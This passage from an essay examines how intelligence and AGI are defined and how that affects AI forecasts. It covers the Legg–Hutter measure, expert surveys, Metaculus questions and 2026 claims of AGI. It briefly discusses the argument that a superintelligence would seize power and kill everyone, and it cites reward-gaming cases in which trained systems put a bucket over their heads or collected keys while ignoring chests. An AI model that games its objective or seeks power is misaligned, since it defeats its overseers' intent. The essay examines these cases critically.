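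The account does not provide a scale for measuring intelligence. A system's overall score for prediction would still depend on which predictions somebody chose to test, and steering is even harder to score. Yudkowsky and Soares can use their meaning of intelligence consistently, which is enough to keep their argument from shifting between meanings, but they cannot use it to work out how quickly a machine will improve.

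The table puts the main claims of their argument in these terms.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence predicts and steers so much better than people that they cannot compete with it in anything of practical importance | Consistent wording, since this is a definition |
| People could build one | Evidence about progress in AI |
| Skill at prediction and steering does not fix the destination | Mostly consistent wording, plus the assumption that knowing what is right does not force a machine to do it |
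| Training would leave the machine steering somewhere that nobody intended | Evidence about what training does |
| It would steer there even if that meant killing everyone | Evidence about how such machines weigh what they want |
| People could not stop it | Consistent wording, if the machine fits the definition |

The claim that people could not stop a superintelligence is part of how If Anyone Builds It defines the word, not a separate prediction. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, distinguishes a superintelligence from "superhuman AI", which might be only mildly smarter than the best humans. It says that it assumes people cannot compete with a superintelligence, and a later chapter defends the assumption. This is legitimate, but it makes it much harder to show that people could build a superintelligence. Anyone who showed that superhuman AI was near,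 and concluded that people would soon be helpless, would have switched from one meaning to the other.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) focuses on whether a machine would go as far as killing everyone. He agrees with defenders of the argument that power helps with almost any goal. But he observes that money would help with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Showing that power would be useful to a machine therefore doesn't establish that it would take all of it regardless of the consequences.

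Thorstad finds a similar gap in the use of "misaligned", which describes an AI whose goals are not the ones people wanted. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, but the argument for catastrophe requires a system that would accept the end of humanity. Training does produce goals that nobody intended. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. When he told GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

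That answer shows that the model can identify what it ought to say, as Dung's professor of ethics can. It is weaker evidence of where a far more capable system would steer. Researchers can learn more by watching what AI systems do when a forbidden shortcut would help them, but they cannot yet test the systems that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

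## Would an agreed definition make the forecasts better?

Häggström defended the argument for AI risk by keeping to one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If forecasters also agreed on one definition, the dates they predict might become more accurate, or at least move closer together. Some researchers have already defined intelligence exactly, and many forecasters have answered precisely worded questions, so there is some evidence about whether this would happen.

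### An exact definition of intelligence

The most ambitious attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which gives a formula for their summary of the seventy definitions, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program, repeatedly chooses an action, and its environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Almost any game or puzzle fits this description. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would change its guess once it noticed that the coins were biased.

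An agent π has a universal intelligence of

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it, which cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all count equally, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

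Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, people taking an intelligence test might have to say what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, but the expression 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of *k*, followed by 58. People who answer 10 are choosing the simpler rule, and an agent that does the same will tend to score well on Legg and Hutter's formula. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to performance in decision making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

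The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one environment, chess, and the formula gives little weight to environments that complex. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance in almost every environment. This ranking fits Bundy's complaint that Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

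### The score depends on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess is a simple environment in a language with a built-in command that sets up the board and the rules, but a complicated one in most other languages. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to choose a reference machine, which in effect means choosing a language.

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

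| Environment | Complexity in one language | Complexity in another language | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Card game | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Market | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the language where the maze is simplest, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.525, and B scores 0.4375, so A is more intelligent. In the other language the weights are 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. A now scores 0.2625 and B scores 0.70, so B is far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

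Mathematicians who study complexity for its own sake can usually ignore this problem. Changing the language changes each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This hardly matters when the shortest program is a million bits long. But the formula uses complexity to set weights, and a ten-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 1,024.

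Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how heavily an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is an imaginary ideal agent that considers every computable environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher than AIXI if AIXI and the formula use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter described an environment in which AIXI's usual first move leads to zero reward forever, while any other first move leads to the maximum reward. A judge could choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, which amounts to making all the others about ten bits more complex. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while an agent that made a different first move would score at least 0.999.

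Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that any program, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter admit that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and nobody would use one to compare real systems. But they know of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural, and a mathematical attempt to single them out failed in 2010. People could agree on a machine, as they once agreed on the length of a meter. The definition would then be exact and shared, but the rankings would partly reflect that choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale because no fact about the world determines how much each ability should count, and their objection applies here too.

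### Nobody can compute the score

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can distinguish those from programs that just need more time.

Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they are offering a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians can give an exact definition of a random sequence as one without any significant pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but statisticians can check for many. Similarly, researchers could estimate an agent's score by testing it in a sample of environments.

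In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to define intelligence more precisely because they believed that researchers trying to build generally intelligent machines would otherwise have no reliable way to measure progress. That now looks too pessimistic, since METR's time horizons and the better benchmarks measure progress fairly well without a definition of intelligence.

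A forecaster using the formula would also need to know how people score on it, which Legg and Hutter do not know. They suggest that people might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. On this definition, a machine might reach human level without being able to do anyone's job, and one that could do most jobs might still score below people, so employers and governments would learn little from a forecast of a machine's score.

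### Two definitions of nearly the same event

Most forecasters define their terms in ordinary words, and small differences in wording can accompany very large differences in the forecasts. The best-known example is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), which surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. All had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and they made up about 15 percent of those invited.

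Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be possible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labor, which applies the same standard to every occupation. They told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

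Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to them, then averaged the curves across researchers. The average reached 50 percent in 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. These dates are not the middle answers, although people often call them medians. The average reached 10 percent much earlier, in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

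The 69-year gap, which Sarma and colleagues also point out, is very odd. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. Two other surveys also found large gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the 50 percent date was 122 years away for full automation and about 45 years away for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for HLMI.

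Grace and colleagues do not know the reason. Before asking about full automation, they asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and which occupation would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Some may have associated occupations with physical work and tasks with thinking, and others may have predicted when businesses would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

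Both terms had written definitions that were nearly equivalent. The gap therefore suggests that forecasters can read a definition and still answer a different question. It is poor evidence that forecasters need a definition, although people often cite it as such.

The format of the question also mattered. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected HLMI to reach fixed probabilities, such as 50 percent, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI by fixed years. Both groups saw the same definition of HLMI, but the 50 percent date was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

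News about AI changed the answers too. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, although its definition stayed the same. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys.

The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much since. Later surveys rely less on a single date for human-level AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced a panel of 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. They started it because public debates about AI rarely lead to forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong. The median expert predicted that by 2030 AI would use 7 percent of US electricity, assist with 18 percent of working hours and provide daily companionship to 15 percent of adults. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*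 reports that the panel has since also forecast when AGI will arrive and how quickly METR's time horizons will grow.

### Averaging over the readings

Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, warns that with a badly defined question, "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions" (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Their answers may still contain useful information, and simple arithmetic shows how an ambiguous word affects them.

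Suppose somebody asks for the probability of "human-level AI by 2047" without saying what it means. A forecaster who isn't sure which reading the questioner has in mind should give

P = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …,

where each *p* is the probability that the event happens on one reading and each *w* is the probability that this reading is the intended one. The weights add up to 1.

In the survey's forecast, HLMI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047. Full automation has a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, so its chance by 2047 must be between 10 and 50 percent. Suppose it is 20 percent. A forecaster who thinks the two readings are equally likely should answer 35 percent (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20). A forecaster who is 90 percent sure that the questioner means HLMI should answer 47 percent. The two agree completely about the future of AI, and their answers differ by 12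 points only because they interpret the question differently.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* similarly recommends combining the survey's answers about HLMI and full automation into one forecast, and finds that the HLMI result has had far more publicity. If the two questions describe the same event, combining the answers is reasonable, because it averages out the effect of the wording. The post expresses only moderate confidence that this would be an improvement.

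People who have to make decisions need separate forecasts for each definition, rather than an average across them. A union negotiating over jobs and a government worried about automated hacking care about different definitions, and neither could learn what it needs to know from an average forecast of 35 percent.

The same arithmetic shows how much an agreed definition could help. In this made-up example, Ana and Ben disagree about both what "human-level AI" means and what will happen.

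| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the term means HLMI | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2047 | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of full automation by 2047 | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of "human-level AI" by 2047 | 57% | 16% |

Ana and Ben are 41 points apart. If they agree that the term means HLMI, Ana will say 60 percent and Ben 40. If they agree that it means full automation, she will say 30 percent and he will say 10. Either definition removes about half of their disagreement, and they would have to discuss AI itself to settle the remaining 20 points.

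A definition might move people's forecasts further apart. Suppose Ana expects HLMI sooner than Ben does, but she takes "human-level AI" to mean full automation, while he takes it to mean HLMI. Both could give human-level AI a 35 percent chance and believe they agree. If the term were then defined as HLMI, Ana would raise her forecast above Ben's.

### Disagreement about the future

Real forecasters seem to be in much the same position as Ana and Ben. Sarma and colleagues, of the research organization RAND, say that people with the same definition and information still disagree because they answer three questions differently: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly the economy would adopt it, and how fast AI would improve once it could do AI research. They also mention a tournament in which experts and highly accurate forecasters still disagreed substantially after months of discussing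 the risks of AI.

Their review summarizes other people's work, and nobody ran an experiment in which only some forecasters received a definition. But the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides some direct evidence, because all its members answer questions with the same written rules. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their answers to a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another.

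The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 30 to 81 percent, the highest tenth were at least 95 percent, and the lowest tenth were 10 percent or less.

Some of the disagreement came from the wording. Experts who gave high probabilities tended to count any meaningful help from AI as substantial assistance, while those who gave low ones tended to be stricter. But most of their reasons concerned AI and mathematics, and a definition of intelligence would not have shown who was right. The optimists pointed to gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to Demis Hassabis's prediction that his company might solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. The pessimists replied that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with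 known techniques, and many of them thought AI would need an entirely new design before it could have the necessary ideas.

Shared definitions can still help when people have to act on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe exercises in 2024 in which participants role-played a crisis over AGI. The participants' policy recommendations varied widely depending on what they took AGI to mean and how much time they thought they had.

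### Clear questions and wrong answers

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". He didn't use the word "intelligence", and his wording is close to the survey's definition of HLMI. People could argue about whether "any work" includes being a priest or a parent, but the prediction was wrong either way, because in 1985 no machine could clean a house or hold an ordinary conversation. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic, and he greatly overestimated how soon similar methods would do everything else.

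Other forecasters have made the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organized a contest on the future of AI. One question concerned MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. Each problem has a single correct answer, so there was almost nothing to interpret. The best AI model at the time solved about 7 percent of them. The forecasters expected about 13 percent by June 2022 and about 50 percent in 2025. In June 2022 a model from Google solved about 50 percent, three years earlier than they expected.

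Clear questions can also produce accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Like the forecasts about MATH, these were short-term predictions of exact scores, so the clarity of the questions cannot explain why they were so much more accurate. The later forecasters may have learned from watching AI beat earlier expectations. If so, clear questions helped them indirectly, because people can learn from a wrong forecast only if they can tell that it was wrong.

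### A proof that does not count yet

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

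In 2023, the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050. The proof came three years after the survey. As late as June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the problems.

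The LEAP experts' performance is harder to judge because their question had much stricter rules. Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If AI only assisted, five specialists must also judge that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

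Under these rules, the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no, although AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even if Alpöge had published the proof in a suitable outlet on the day he announced it, the two years would not end until November 2028. He may also struggle to publish it at all. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Clay Mathematics Institute can decide whether a library of code qualifies, since its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives it sole authority to interpret or change the rules.

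The answer for 2030 is uncertain. After Grigori Perelman published his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems previously solved, the institute took about seven years to announce that he had met the conditions. If it takes as long again and Alpöge publishes in 2027, the announcement will come in 2034, too late for the 2030 question but in time for the 2040 one.

Mayland had noticed the two-year rule and gave only a 2 percent chance for 2027, reasoning that somebody would have had to propose a solution before the end of 2025. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040. The median expert's 10 percent for 2027 is hard to defend on the exact wording, since nobody seemed about to publish a proof in the next few months. Perhaps many experts overlooked the rule and were estimating when AI would find a proof. Others said that the rule made the early dates almost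 impossible, so we can infer little from their low numbers about how good they expected AI to become at mathematics.

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus answered two more versions of the question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem without human help and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 people estimated the chance that AI would solve the next of the problems, whenever that happened. The table shows how much the wording matters now that there is a proof.

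| Who asked | What has to happen | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI is able to solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem | 50% by 2050 | It has happened, unless Alpöge's guidance disqualifies it |
| LEAP | AI solves one or substantially assists, and the Clay institute recognizes the solution | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Not yet, and almost certainly not by 2027 |
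| Metaculus | AI solves one independently, in a peer-reviewed journal | Median date of August 2035 | Not yet, because a person guided the search |
| Metaculus | AI solves the next one | 40% | Depends on whether a joint proof counts as solved by AI |

The LEAP question is the most carefully worded of the four, and the panel's organizers should have little trouble deciding the answer in 2040. But they made the answer easy to decide by asking partly about the procedures of a mathematics institute. Grace and colleagues asked more directly about what AI can do, so we learn more from their question about how badly researchers underestimated AI, even though people could argue about Alpöge's role.

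A clear question also lets the organizers score the forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the proof by 2040, Mayland's 80 percent will score 0.04, the median expert's 60 percent will score 0.16, and a forecast of 10 percent will score 0.81.

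One question is not enough to show who forecasts well. Someone who gave an event a 20 percent chance may have judged it perfectly even if it happened, because such events should happen about one time in five. To find out, the organizers would need to compare many forecasts with what happened. Murphy and colleagues' panel could eventually provide such a record, because its members answer new questions every month, many of them about the next few years. Forecasts about 2040 will take much longer to score, however well the terms are defined.

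## Can anyone tell whether a forecast of AGI has come true?

LEAP's organizers will be able to settle their question about the Millennium Prize Problems because they named an institute whose decision counts. People who forecast AGI rarely name a judge, so people could still be arguing after 2030 about whether a forecast of "AGI by 2030" was right.

### The clarity test

Decision analysts, who help organizations make choices under uncertainty, have a standard way to check whether a question is clear enough to forecast. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found the field in the 1960s, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but refuses to make judgments. A question passes the clarity test if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the new restaurant be serving meals on January 1, 2030?" passes. "Will the new restaurant succeed?" fails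 because the clairvoyant knows how many meals the restaurant will serve and how much its owners will earn, but not what they would count as success.

A clairvoyant who knows how every AI system will perform at every task in 2030, and what it will cost to run, still couldn't judge the forecast "AGI by 2030" without asking which tasks count and how many of them a system may fail. The clairvoyant would also have to ask whether to compare the system with an average adult or an expert, whether several systems may share the work, and whether a system that a company has not released counts. The forecaster could answer some of these questions in a few words. The choice between an average adult and an expert matters more, because AI might draft contracts better than most people years before it drafts them better than a good lawyer.

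A question can pass the test even if other people can't find out the answer. "Will some company have an unreleased model that can design a working virus?" may be clear to the clairvoyant, but the public might never learn the answer.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has the best-known attempts to write AGI questions whose outcomes can be checked. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets four requirements that a single system must meet. A later Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, sets four harder ones.

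| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner silver prize | Passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges who try hard to unmask it |
| Knowledge and language | 90% on the Winograd challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to | At least 75% in every subject of the MMLU exam, and 90% on average |
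| Problem solving | Does as well as the top quarter of students on SAT mathematics, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Acting | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median forecast, October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
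| Median forecast, later | September 3, 2027 (2026) | April 15, 2030 (December 2026) |

These requirements are much clearer than "AGI", but their wording still makes them hard to judge. Nobody ever won the Loebner silver prize, and the contest last ran in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the answer "Ambiguous". Judges of the weak question therefore have to decide what would have won the prize.

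In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak requirements as met, all but the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT. But Anthony asked for a single system that meets every requirement. A newer model could presumably do all three, but it must also have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train their models on much of the internet, where old exams are easy to find. Because they don't publish a list of what they used, Metaculus can't count the exams, although the clairvoyant could.

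The harder question uses the MMLU exam, and researchers who rechecked part of that exam in 2024 found errors in more than half of the virology questions they examined. A system that knew more virology than the people who wrote the answer key might therefore miss the 75 percent mark in that subject.

Between October 2025 and December 2026, forecasters moved the date for general AI forward by about three years but hardly moved the date for weakly general AI. One likely reason is that the question about weakly general AI no longer depends much on how capable AI is. It requires somebody to train or test a leading model on a 1984 video game, under a limit on practice time, and show that it followed the rule about exams, which AI companies have little reason to do.

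Forecasts that build on such a definition can give odd results. In Metaculus' 2026 list of AGI questions, the median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28.1 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the list's date for general AI. Yet a superintelligence should be able to assemble a model car, as the general AI question requires. The sum of two medians need not be the median of the total, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, anyone who read only the question titles would think that forecasters expected superintelligence before AGI.

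### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Within a week Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had said so before, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’*. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

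Brockman was open about the lack of a test for AGI. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought most people's threshold would fall somewhere around Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

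That is still a forecast of a sort. It would be wrong if most people in 2028 denied that any of the three models was AGI, and an opinion poll could establish that. But the poll would measure how people use the word, which is also what Turing was forecasting when he predicted how people would speak of machines thinking.

Some forecasters avoid defining AGI by asking whether someone will announce it. Metaculus asked whether a major AI lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and the answer was no. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would declare by July 31, 2026 that AGI had been achieved in its country. The announcement must be formal and use the term, and claims by companies don't count. These questions are easier to judge, but they are about public claims, which may not match what has been built. A company might claim AGI early to attract investors,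 or stay silent to avoid regulation.

Even a question about what labs claim can have borderline cases. Suppose Metaculus had asked whether a major lab would claim AGI in 2026. The president of OpenAI said that he personally thought the company had achieved it, but then declined to declare it formally. Judges could reasonably resolve the question either way, unless the rules specified whether an executive's personal opinion counts.

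### Comparing Astra with the tests

The AGI Society responded on September 10 by comparing what people knew about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. It found that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Some of the older proposals require a body, such as Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. For the Turing test, the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

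Astra's benchmark scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer and 41.4 percent on a test of automating office work. People could argue that Astra was or wasn't AGI by choosing which score to cite.

The AGI Society also included a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed that completing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of a system's generality. One task is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that software can check, so a computer could judge the result. Another, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, would fail the clarity test unless Marcus and Brundage named a jury.

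Days after Brockman's remarks, OpenAI presented a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes problem. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the work of several, and Mollick's count makes that mistake. A forecaster could avoid the problem by stating in advance whether a company's systems may be counted together. They probably should be counted together if the concern is AI's effects, since a company can use all its models at once.

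### What the rival definitions say

Researchers have proposed several definitions that are more precise than Brockman's, and they give different verdicts.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind replace the single threshold with a scale in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. A general system is "Emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. It is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, and "Expert" if it matches the top tenth of skilled adults. There are two higher levels. In 2023 they rated the best chatbots as Emerging AGI, and they thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

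"Competent AGI by 2030" is a clearer forecast than "AGI by 2030" because it specifies whom to compare the system with, but it still doesn't specify the tasks. Models usually match or beat skilled people at METR's coding tasks, which would make them at least Competent at programming, but they still miscount mugs in a picture. Whether a model is Competent at "most" tasks therefore depends on how many of the chosen tasks resemble coding and how many resemble counting.

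*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, does specify the tasks. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities drawn from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as a person does.

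The total depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. If long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score about 44. But the weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because it needs full marks for every ability. I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine also avoids depending on weights, but under both definitions a single weakness is enough to disqualify a system. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to Astra's.

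François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, thinks skill at any fixed set of tasks is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can produce it with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In ARC-AGI-3, a system enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules by playing. Fortune (2026) reports scores of 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 30 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

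According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning from one request to the next. In November a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A forecast that AI would solve ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 therefore came true with the adapted setups but not with the standard one. Fortune reports a standard score of 66 percent for the original Astra, so even whether that model passed 65 percent depends on the source.

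These results also raise the question of what counts as part of the system. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a model stores a memory in its own weights or in a file, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and his co-authors disagree, because they think long inputs and similar workarounds hide a missing ability. Employers may agree with Brockman, since a person with amnesia who keeps excellent notes can do some jobs, but a psychologist may agree with Hendrycks.

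ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, warns that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is AGI. Chollet has suggested instead that AGI will be here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, AGI had not arrived by November 2026, when the best models still sometimes failed questions in Humanity's First Exam. This may be the most useful of the proposals for a forecaster, because a skeptic can always try to produce another test. But it needs a time limit and a rule for how reliable the AI has to be, and a few odd failures that matter to nobody could keep it from being met.

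### Who gets to decide

If several definitions are reasonable, whoever chooses among them has power. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, which can affect share prices, regulation and research budgets. An interested party's definition may still be good, but outsiders have reason to ask who wrote it, who gains if AGI is declared, who certifies the result, whether anyone can appeal and who may change the rules.

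Aguilera Briones used six approaches to assess the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025. A definition based on performance supported the claim, but DeepMind's levels, the psychological approach of Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Chollet's approach did not. Definitions based on economic value gave no clear answer, because nobody had shown how much human work the systems could replace. The sixth approach is to refuse a yes-or-no answer.

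The definition that yields a yes also gives the most discretion to the person making the claim, who can choose both the tasks and the people to compare the system with. That is a good reason to distrust a company's announcement that it has built AGI, though it doesn't show that the announcement is false. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and other judges might score the definitions differently. The verdict on Chollet's approach also looks less secure now. It rested on a 2025 contest in which the best entry solved 24 percent of an earlier set of ARC puzzles.

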